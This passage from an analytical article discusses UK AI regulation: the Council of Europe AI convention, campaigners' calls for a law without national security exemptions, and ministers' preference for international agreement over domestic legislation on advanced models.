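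The convention would change less than its place in the letter implies. The Council of Europe, which also drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, opened the AI convention for signature in September 2024. It commits countries to keeping their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UK signed immediately but is not yet bound because it has not ratified the convention. Stephenson told the committee in February that she understood the government intended to ratify it. She thought the convention would bring existing standards together without creating new regulatory powers, and Malcolm said it would not materially change the ICO's powers.

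Ratifying the convention would not oblige the UK to set up a single regulator, because each country can use one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance. Countries can also exclude activities that protect national security, so the campaigners' demand for a law without exemptions goes well beyond the treaty they want ratified. ORG has reason to oppose exemptions, since it says officials cite national security to avoid answering questions about AI in immigration decisions. But an intelligence agency could hardly publish the details of every system it uses, so some form of closed oversight would be a more realistic demand.

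Ministers have recently concentrated on international agreement. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention an AI Bill in the announcement. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would put common international safeguards ahead of dedicated legislation at home.

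The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting a new law on the most advanced models because Britain might lose access to them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin adds that officials fear a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models.

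These are substantial objections to the part of the committee's bill that deals with developers. An American company might well delay a British release if it needed a British regulator's permission first, and the institute depends on such companies' cooperation. The objections to ORG's proposal are much weaker, because a developer could still release a model in Britain on the same day as everywhere else, even if a department had to get approval before using it to refuse benefits. Byrne argues that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain, and this is easiest to do when the state is the customer.

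Reynolds was not responding to the committee's report, which is mostly about how organisations use AI and what happens to the people affected. He spoke three weeks after the deadline for a formal reply to the report, and none had come to light by then.
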